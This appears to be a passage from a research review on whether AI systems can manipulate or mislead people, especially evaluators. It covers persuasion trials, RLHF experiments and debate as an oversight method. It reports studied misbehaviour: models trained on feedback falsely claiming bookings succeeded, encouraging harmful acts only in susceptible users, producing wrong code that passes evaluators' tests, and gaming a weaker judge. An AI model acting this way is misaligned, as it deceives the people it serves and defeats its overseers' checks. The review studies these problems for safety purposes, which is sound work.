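For a result of 52%, p is 4%. A network that was not used to design the alterations chose as intended 85.3% of the time, which gives a p of 71%. By the usual statistical standards, detecting the difference between 52% and 50% takes about 4,900 choices, so an experimenter with enough participants could detect it, but no viewer could do so by watching their own behaviour.

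Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks respond to some of the same subtle statistical regularities in natural images. Two very different network designs produced alterations that influenced people, which suggests that the effect isn't specific to one design. People preferred alterations with stronger edges, so edge strength is one identifiable part of the pattern, though the correlation was only 0.16. Some pictures influenced separate groups of participants, so a second reviewer could make the same error as the first.

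Researchers still disagree about how much people and networks have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often anticipate the label a machine would give to an image designed to fool it. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* argues that the agreement is weak and depends on which images and answers the experimenters choose. For instance, a network labelled a picture of a fluorescent orange curve "volcano". People can easily guess that label if nothing else on the list is orange, but the researchers also offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". All of these experiments force people to choose from a short list, whereas an evaluator can usually say that none of the answers is right or ask for more information.

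### From simple tasks to conversation

More recent work has begun to tailor image alterations to particular viewers and to study more complex decisions. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generated images near the borders between a network's categories, where people are likely to disagree about what they see, and used limited behavioural data to match networks to those differences. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) uses altered images to change brain activity. *Position* (2025) concerns decisions people make with an AI's advice, and introduces a timing-based attack to show how acting in sequence makes people vulnerable.

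Explanations of an AI's advice are closer still to what evaluators read. Researchers have modelled how people combine AI advice with its explanations, then altered the explanations to push people towards chosen decisions. People's decisions shifted, and they often noticed nothing wrong with the explanations. This is better evidence about oversight than the experiments with squares and omelettes, although people's failure to notice isn't enough to establish the hidden-pattern claim.

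A conversation allows far more possible moves than any of the three games. In the game with squares, the steering network had four possible moves per turn, since each of the two squares either gave a reward or did not. A twenty-word reply drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10⁸⁰ forms, most of them nonsense. The steering network also received the result of each move immediately, whereas a reader may leave a conversation without revealing what they now believe. The players had no other source of information about the squares, but an evaluator can look up a drug interaction or ask a pharmacist.

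Other differences favour the machine. A language model can already produce sensible replies, so it doesn't have to search from scratch, and people reveal more about themselves by writing a paragraph than by choosing left or right. In his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (2023), Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both of the Google image studies, called targeted manipulation one of his largest fears about AI in the medium term. He expects it to become more powerful as AI becomes more capable, and imagines video, audio and text generated live for one particular brain. Neither image study tested this, and Veerabadran and his co-authors say it is an open question whether altering an image could make a face look more trustworthy.

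RLHF already has much the same structure as the experiments of Dezfouli and his co-authors, with the model of human ratings in place of the imitation network. In both, a network trains against predictions of human choices, and training reinforces whatever outputs lead to the desired predictions. But developers intend the ratings to track quality, while the target square was arbitrary. A model of ratings also usually judges one answer at a time, without following a person's history.

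A steering network that practices on an imitation of people may learn to exploit mistakes in the imitation that real people don't share. In the game with squares, the simulated players chose the target 76.4% of the time and the real ones 70%, so about three-quarters of the effect above chance carried over to real people. Conversation involves many more situations that an imitation could get wrong, so more of the effect might disappear. For their own setting, Dezfouli and colleagues suggest adding the data from unsuccessful attempts to the imitation's training, training the steering network again, and repeating the process. A developer who regularly retrains an assistant on its users' reactions is doing something similar, whether or not anyone wants the assistant to steer them.

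## Trials of AI persuasion

Most chatbots that researchers have tested as persuaders never practised on people, or on a simulation of people as the steering networks did. In a typical trial, researchers instruct an ordinary language model to change a person's mind, let the two talk, and then compare that person's opinion with those of people who talked about something else. Because researchers assign the conversations at random, they can fairly easily establish whether the model changed people's opinions, but finding out why a conversation worked is harder.

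### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with people ranging from random volunteers to world champion debaters. They ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. They preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting any data.

In the first three experiments, participants rated how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic.

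| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The selected laypeople came from the top tenth of 1,154 competitors in an online persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they voted on which positions everyone would argue. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. In every group except the random laypeople, the best performer won £1,000.

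None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments was estimated to be as persuasive as the AI. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's. Of the participants who began by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with a person, depending on the group.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and his co-authors describe the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6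 pence, but the AI's lead of 14.7 pence is clear.

These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. After four and a half months, neither still had a detectable effect on donations.

The newsletter Import AI (2026) quoted the paper's original conclusion that AI was a better conversational persuader than the best-prepared and most expert people the researchers could recruit. A later version of the paper limits the claim to text conversation and the people tested. This change is sensible because the canvassers had to type to strangers, and experienced negotiators or a participant's own friends might have been more persuasive.

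### Where the lead comes from

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each to write. The AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. To find out whether these differences explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and his co-authors first tried to improve the debaters and then to handicap the AI.

For the first test, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote slightly longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. They trailed the AI by 6.0 points in the experiment before coaching and by 4.1 points in the one after it.

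For the second test, the researchers delayed the AI's replies to match the debaters' typing speed and limited their length. The models followed instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers reset the target each day. If E is the average length they wanted, M the average so far and p the share of conversations already completed, the new target was

(E − pM) / (1 − p)

For example, if they wanted an average of 51 words and the first half of the conversations had averaged 61, they would set a target of 41 for the second half. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

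When everyone was limited to about 50 words per message, the AI chose its words no more effectively than people who had spent years learning to argue. This is evidence against hidden psychological insight as the main cause of the AI's lead when messages can be longer. A persuader who knew which words work best on people should keep an advantage under the limit, because choosing words well should, if anything, matter more when there are fewer of them.

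The researchers think the AI won by supplying more information. Limiting its messages cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, it made no clear difference whether the persuader was a human or an AI.

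Participants' ratings support the same conclusion. When the researchers limited the AI, ratings of its arguments and of how much participants had learned each fell by about 12 points, while ratings of feeling understood and enjoyment fell by about half as much. These ratings are weaker evidence, because people often don't know what influenced them. In the donation experiment, participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques they were asked about, which the researchers acknowledge may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

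It is unclear why answers with more claims are more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include one that convinces a particular person. If each claim had a 3% chance of convincing that person, at least one would succeed 31% of the time with 12 claims and 68% of the time with 37. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. An AI could exploit that tendency, but psychologists already know about it, and anyone can notice that an answer is long.

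### What a tie at human speed cannot exclude

The limits on the AI reduced both the number of claims it made and its choices of wording, since a 55-word message offers far fewer choices than a 294-word one. If the AI had been influencing people through hundreds of small choices, as Wei Dai's comparison with image classifiers suggests, shortening its messages would have weakened that influence too. The experiment shows that the AI's lead depends on volume or speed, but the evidence that claims explain it is correlational.

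The correlation also fits poorly with the tie between the coached debaters and the limited AI. The reported increase implies that the debaters made about 4.6 checkable claims per conversation, while the AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. The debaters apparently persuaded more with each claim, so something besides the number of claims must matter. This doesn't support the case for hidden machine insight, because the people had the advantage per claim.

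Another limit is that the researchers instructed the AI to persuade by providing information. They chose this strategy because it had worked best in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the British experiment that Simon describes. That experiment tested eight strategies, several drawn from psychology, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Models told to provide facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only "Be as persuasive as you can". Moral reframing, which adapts an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, a style that campaigners use in long personal conversations, did worse than the basic instruction. So current models did not gain from at least two well-known psychological methods, though the experiment didn't test methods that nobody has named.

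One part of the 2025 study comes closer to searching for such methods. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's belief. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one that this model rated most persuasive. This is much like RLHF, with change of belief in place of approval. It made two open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive on average, but commercial models only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were more alike.

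For the open-source models, the method also added 1.15 claims per conversation. In the comparison of strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, so the added claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points, leaving nearly 2 points unexplained. This calculation is rough, because an extra claim may add more persuasion when a model makes few claims. The selected replies may also have been clearer or more relevant. Nobody has yet shown what produced the remaining difference. An experiment that kept the facts fixed while this kind of selection chose the wording would test the hidden-pattern claim much better than another contest with debaters.

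Even if the volume of claims fully explains AI's persuasiveness, it is a problem for oversight, because participants in the 2026 experiments could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling well informed as accurate ones were. In the 2025 study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Some of this influence therefore works by deceiving people, which is manipulation, and it requires no special knowledge of human psychology.

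But the number of claims is easier to control than a hidden pattern. An evaluator who takes two minutes to check a claim would need 74 minutes for 37 claims and 24 minutes for 12, so a developer could limit the length of answers or require the system to put its main evidence first. Knowing the subject also helps people resist persuasion somewhat. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

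### Personal data

If an AI's influence came from a good model of people, information about the particular person should make it more persuasive. Results conflict on whether it does. Salvi and colleagues, in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), found that personal data helped GPT-4 persuade people, but in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, it helped very little.

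Hackenburg's team tried three methods of personalizing the model's replies. They added the person's initial rating and written reasons to the model's instructions. They trained models on successful conversations together with those details and nine others, such as age and party. They also gave the same information to the model that selected replies. The average gain was 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method gained more than 1 point in any experiment.

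A review of earlier trials can't settle whether personal data makes AI more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, but only Salvi's used personal data. It lists 300 participants for that study's comparison between people and a personalised GPT-4. A trial that splits 300 people into two equal groups can reliably detect only differences of about a third of a standard deviation or more. It could not reliably detect a gain as small as 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and small studies that do find an effect often overestimate it. The larger study is therefore the better guide for political opinions, though personal data may be more useful in a debate or for other subjects.

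These trials also test only what a model gains from a profile supplied in advance. Even without one, a chatbot can respond to what the person writes. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Some of that difference may come from adapting to the person, and some must come from the extra room for information. Nobody has separated the two effects, so the weak effect of profiles doesn't show that models learn little about a person during a conversation.

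The review's main result was that language models and people were about equally persuasive. The models' average lead was 0.02 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The contrast with the large leads of 2026 may be due to the studies reviewed, which ran up to May 2025 and used models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4. In five of the twelve comparisons, participants read a single message of fewer than 200 words, which would give little advantage to an AI that persuades better by supplying more information. When Hölbling and colleagues considered several features together, conversations favoured the models more than single messages did, but they warn that twelve comparisons are too few for this analysis to be reliable.

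### Assistants with a hidden goal

The political trials mostly tested open argument, even when some of the claims were wrong. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested assistants that were supposed to help people but worked against them, in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Each of the 233 participants considered three hypothetical situations about either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking with an assistant for at least ten turns.

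All the assistants ran on GPT-4o. One had instructions to help the user. Another had a secret goal of steering the user to a particular harmful option, which earned it 100 points. Either of the other two harmful options earned 50, and the good option earned none. A third assistant had the same goal and a list of established manipulation tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

| Assistant | Shifts to a harmful option, purchases | Shifts to a harmful option, emotional problems |
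|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Secret goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Secret goal and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8% for the helpful assistant and 62.3% for the one with only a secret goal, but the gap is large in both sets of figures.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough and that sophisticated tactics add little. Akbulut and colleagues similarly found that a model's use of more manipulative cues did not clearly change more beliefs. However, even the assistant without the list of tactics was told to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and personality-related weaknesses before each reply, and all three assistants had the user's personality scores. The experiment therefore shows that a list of named tactics added little to GPT-4o's existing knowledge of people, and it can't show whether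 that knowledge mattered. Each group also had only about 39 people, so the list could have changed the rate of harmful choices by ten points without being detected.

Some participants raised the possibility, without being asked, that the assistant had ulterior motives. For purchases, 13.2% of those with the secretly motivated assistant did so, compared with 28.9% of those whose assistant also had the tactics and none of those with the helpful assistant. The tactics seem to have made the manipulation easier to notice but no more effective. For emotional problems, fewer than 10% of participants in any group raised the possibility.

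These assistants hid their goal, but not necessarily their method. Participants could not look up the unnamed products, so an assistant could succeed by praising the wrong one. Telling users about the goal might have protected most of them. The experiment supports the influence claim but doesn't test the hidden-pattern claim.

### Outside the laboratory

Researchers disagree about how much of this influence would carry over to ordinary life. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an assessment for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) accepts that AI beats expert persuaders in experiments. But Linch rates the persuasive ability of today's systems between that of an average person and an average professional, because their visible effects on the world seem smaller than the experiments would suggest. Linch also criticises the donation result, since people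 who give away part of a £1 bonus may behave differently when the sums are larger.

Part of this disagreement comes from the definition of persuasion. Linch includes building relationships, capturing attention and creating new ideologies, and a 14-minute chat tests none of these. Linch also admits to giving an overall impression of real-world effects more weight than the limited experiments, with moderate uncertainty. That is reasonable for mass movements, which people would notice, but such an impression is weaker evidence about small influences on individual decisions, which nobody would see without a control group.

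Simon argues that the difficulty lies in getting people's attention and changing views they already hold. Unlike an experiment, which pays people to stay in the conversation, a campaign has to persuade them to start one. He cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. This is a real saving, but much smaller than one might expect given that AI can write 294 words in under a second.

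In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), David Rand, a co-author of the 2025 persuasion study, describes an experiment in which conversations of about six minutes with AI models changed people's choice of presidential candidate. He estimates that the effect was perhaps three to four times that of a standard political advertisement, and attributes it to the models' ability to explain a lot of information clearly. By that estimate, an advertisement that reached four times as many people would have at least as large a total effect.

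However, attention is less of an obstacle when people approach the chatbot themselves. Marketplace also reports on a candidate for a transit board in the Denver area whose adviser expected voters to ask chatbots about the election before voting. The chatbots didn't recognise the election, so he created profiles for himself and his opponents on an election website for the chatbots to find.

Experiments may also understate what an AI can do when its operators ignore ethical limits. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o based on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. In OpenAI's test, contractors rated the model's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. Researchers in Zurich then secretly ran accounts on the forum itself, and these ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. The two figures measure different things, so the gap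 may be weak evidence that the laboratory test understated the model's ability. The accounts also posed as, among others, a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. This manipulation was effective, but it used deceptions that people have long known about.

One argument in the online discussion *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* is that a more capable AI could also influence a person's allies and most of the information they see, so that everyone they trusted already agreed with it. The AI might then not need to win any single conversation. Others reply that human experts already advise politicians on matters the politicians don't fully understand, and democracies have coped. That comparison seems fair as long as decision-makers can still follow the reasoning and consult advisers who disagree, but it fails if every adviser depends on the same system.

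None of the trials has tested repeated conversations over months, which are common on companion apps. Changes in opinion faded in the 2026 follow-up, which suggests that one conversation has little lasting effect, but another conversation may renew the effect before it fades.

Evaluators resemble the participants in these experiments more than voters do. A developer pays them to read what the system writes, so its output already has their attention. A persuasive effect that fades within months still lasts long enough to get the system approved. But unlike most of the participants, evaluators have time to check the system's claims elsewhere.

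## Experiments on training for approval and on helping judges

In the persuasion trials, researchers instructed models to change people's minds. Training a model for approval can teach it what misleads evaluators even without such an instruction. Some experiments have tested whether this happens, and others have tested whether a second AI that argues against the first can help evaluators notice when they are being misled.

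### How a reward selects a pattern nobody has described

Suppose a developer trains a model on questions about medicines. For each question, the model writes several answers that differ at random in content, order and wording. A reward model that imitates earlier human ratings scores them. The training algorithm then makes the choices in the high-scoring answers slightly more likely and those in the low-scoring answers slightly less likely. The algorithm doesn't identify which choices affected the score, but over many thousands of answers, coincidences cancel out, and any feature that tends to raise the score becomes more common.

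If training finds the best trade-off between the reward and the usual penalty for moving away from the starting point, the chance of each possible answer is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If a turn of phrase adds d to the reward of any answer that contains it, and is otherwise unrelated to the reward, training multiplies the odds of that phrase by e^(d/β). With d = 0.1 and β = 0.05, a phrase that appeared in 5% of answers will appear in 28%. Nobody has to notice or describe the phrase for this to happen.

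Weaker features are harder to spot. Suppose a hundred of them each add 0.01 to the reward and appear in half the answers before training. After training, each appears in 55%, and together they raise the average reward about twice as much as the single phrase did. A reviewer would need about 1,600 answers from before training and 1,600 from after to detect the change in any one feature, and would have to know which feature to count.

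This process can reinforce a feature only if the feature turns up by chance and the reward model has learned it from the ratings. As with the steering networks, some of what the model learns to exploit may be quirks of the reward model that people don't share. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies the same process for sycophancy, giving conditions under which preference data biases the reward and the biased reward then shifts the model's behaviour.

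### Wrong answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training for approval affects people's ability to judge a model's work. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could see the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, and most people would need a quarter of an hour to read it. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, using their own test cases if they wished. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether they were judging the model from before or after training.

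For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained to predict people's verdicts on similar arguments and one trained to predict general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded those that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

| | Questions, specialised reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
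|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' errors, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval of wrong outputs | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. With the specialised reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. Their errors also rose by more than their approval did, which implies that they rejected more right answers as well as accepting more wrong ones.

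Before training, the model sometimes invented nonsensical evidence, and it might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, it invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently. Its incorrect programs had typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training they could pass all three to five, although the model had never seen those tests. The programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on testing. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting models' wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. A probe that could almost perfectly detect sabotage deliberately trained into another model did little better than chance on programs from the model trained for approval.

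In the programs, training exploited a habit that the researchers had already described and had built the reward to imitate. The unreadable code is closer to a pattern that nobody had described, because readability was not part of the reward.

### A dispute about the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the code for this experiment. The passages used in training were cut so short that in 86–88% of cases they no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model did not receive the passage. The trained model could therefore seldom learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to make its answers convincing.

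They repeated the training for the general reward with full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward while its real performance gets worse. They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text. But when they removed the text again and kept the other changes, the model still did not hack the reward, though its accuracy stayed near chance, so the change of model or prompting must have mattered too. They did not repeat the tests on people.

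The programming task had milder problems. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs.

The LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team, who say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate real raters, who don't have time to check a long source. Some raters do lack the time, for example when they judge a summary of a 200-page contract. But the experiment then shows what happens when correctness has almost no effect on the reward, and it doesn't measure how often ordinary RLHF comes close to that. The human results are still striking, because evaluators who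 had the full passage approved most of the wrong answers.

### Learning which users to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied training language models on thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by other language models.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained for safety. They repeatedly collected its conversations with simulated users and trained it on the users' ratings. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy-like setting, where users rewarded encouragement, it learned to support drug use, theft and violence.

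The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible in this way. The descriptions implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The model learned to encourage the susceptible users and to give everyone else sensible advice. It still told the two groups apart when the descriptions did not say that anyone was gullible.

Targeting earns the model more good ratings than treating everyone alike, because the susceptible 2% of users rate encouragement well and the other 98% prefer sensible advice. It also makes the behaviour hard to find. A reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible user. The trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

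Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. The researchers also had another model filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but training then reinforced talking users out of booking, which the filter recognised less well. For example, the assistant asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

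The researchers wrote the susceptibility into the simulated users, so the experiment shows that training can find a weakness in a small group, but not how many real people have one. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the particular annotator who will judge its answer. It can therefore learn only what works on annotators in general, which makes them safer than users in this respect. Training on real users' feedback has since made a deployed assistant, GPT-4o, more sycophantic in a 2025 update.

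### Later evidence on training and sycophancy

Newer experiments have found similar problems without the missing passages. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The researchers had the correct answers, but the judge did not. Accuracy rose to about 73% and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. This is good evidence that a much more capable model than Wen's can learn through training to exploit an evaluator's errors, though the evaluator was not a person.

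*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, the share of a model's answers that received evaluators' highest rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. On one benchmark, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). On a political neutrality benchmark, weasel words increased by 9.8% and the other three by about 4% to 6%.

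These results support the usual explanation that sycophancy comes mainly from training on human preferences. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of such preferences, which found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training and found that most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. The table gives averages over the three models.

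| | After initial training on text | After imitating example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer under pressure | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Sycophancy increased most when the models learned to imitate example answers. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. Yang and colleagues also identified a direction in each model's activations that was associated with sycophancy, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. The datasets that activated it most were all collections of example answers. This suggests that those examples caused the behaviour but, as the researchers acknowledge, doesn't prove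 it.

Preference training may still matter more than the table suggests. These models learned from fixed pairs of better and worse answers, while the training in Wen's and Williams's experiments repeatedly produced new answers and reinforced whatever scored well, which gives a model more chances to discover a trick. If the example answers came from assistants already trained for approval, the models' sycophancy could also have come indirectly from that training.

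Sycophancy is also hard to measure. A model may change its answer because the user's claim strongly influenced it or because it was never confident in that answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* argues that counting changed answers does not distinguish these causes, and that later training mostly affects how firmly a model holds its answers. The falling percentages in the first row of the table are therefore hard to interpret. All these tests also cover only sycophancy that researchers can already describe.

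### Why an opponent might help

Another AI could help evaluators. In an early experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult questions with an unreliable chatbot. People using the chatbot did substantially better than the chatbot alone or people without it. Models can also criticize another model's work. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), these criticisms have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invent problems.

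In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and his co-workers proposed a more competitive arrangement called debate. Two equally capable AIs argue for different answers to a question and reply to each other over several turns. Each is rewarded if the judge, usually a person, picks its side. In the medicine case, one AI might say that the two drugs are safe together and the other that they aren't. The second could point to an interaction listed in a reference book, so the judge would only have to check one entry.

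In a debate, the opposing AI might also expose manipulation. It learned about people from the same training, so it may recognise the pattern the other AI is exploiting, and it gains by telling the judge. It could restate the argument in plainer words and ask whether it was still convincing. The judge could then compare the two versions, which the evaluator in the medicine case never had the chance to do. Debate depends on the assumption that defending a lie is harder than exposing it.

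Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Consultancy roughly imitates ordinary RLHF, where nobody argues the other side. Some studies choose the consultant's answer at random, so it argues for a wrong answer half the time.

### Results with judges

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judge could not read. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges find the right answer, and the judges became more accurate when the researchers optimised the debaters to be more persuasive. This is encouraging because it suggests that persuasive skill in a debate can help judges reach the truth. But the debaters' main advantage over the judges was access to the text, rather than greater intelligence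 or knowledge of people.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker language models standing in for human judges. Debate gave better results than consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side to argue. But when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. The comparison with consultancy somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, since a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time can easily make a judge less accurate.

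Later studies used human judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to assess factual claims. Debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1% among the mainstream judges and from 62.0% to 69.0% among the sceptics. With a single consultant, the accuracy of mainstream judges fell from 63.4% to 55.9%.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as "mirror life". By design, about half the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy under consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

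The improvement under debate is statistically significant, but the debate group started below 50%, so judges who ignored the debate and guessed would also have improved. The percentages imply about 92 judges in one group and 80 in the other, and with groups of that size, the nine-point difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could easily be due to chance. Among AI judges, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but that fall was not statistically significant. A developer therefore can't assume that an AI judge is a good substitute for a human one, or that a result with AI judges will hold for people.

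### Training the debaters

Most of these studies measured whether existing models could help a judge. If developers used debate in training, the debaters would have many chances to learn what wins. In the 2026 experiment with mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues compared ordinary training with a version in which one model both wrote solutions and criticised them. If a fraction r of the judge's votes accepted a solution, the writer's reward was r and the critic's was 1 − r.

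With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable a guide to correctness for much longer than without it. Accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%, and then held steady instead of falling. The two-point gain is small, but it closed about 45% of the gap between ordinary training and training on the correct answers, which reached 77.3%. The steadiness may be more useful than the higher peak, because developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

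Debate worked only after the researchers restricted the critic. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Limiting criticisms to 150 words prevented this, but it also left the critic less room to explain real errors. The researchers think that without some such restriction, models trained through debate will probably exploit the judge by default. The word limit worked because the researchers knew that the judge favoured length, so this approach can't address a preference that nobody has noticed.

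### Oversight as the gap grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels and colleagues, treats oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. It uses Elo scores, the rating system familiar from chess, in which a player who is g points weaker than the opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(g/400))

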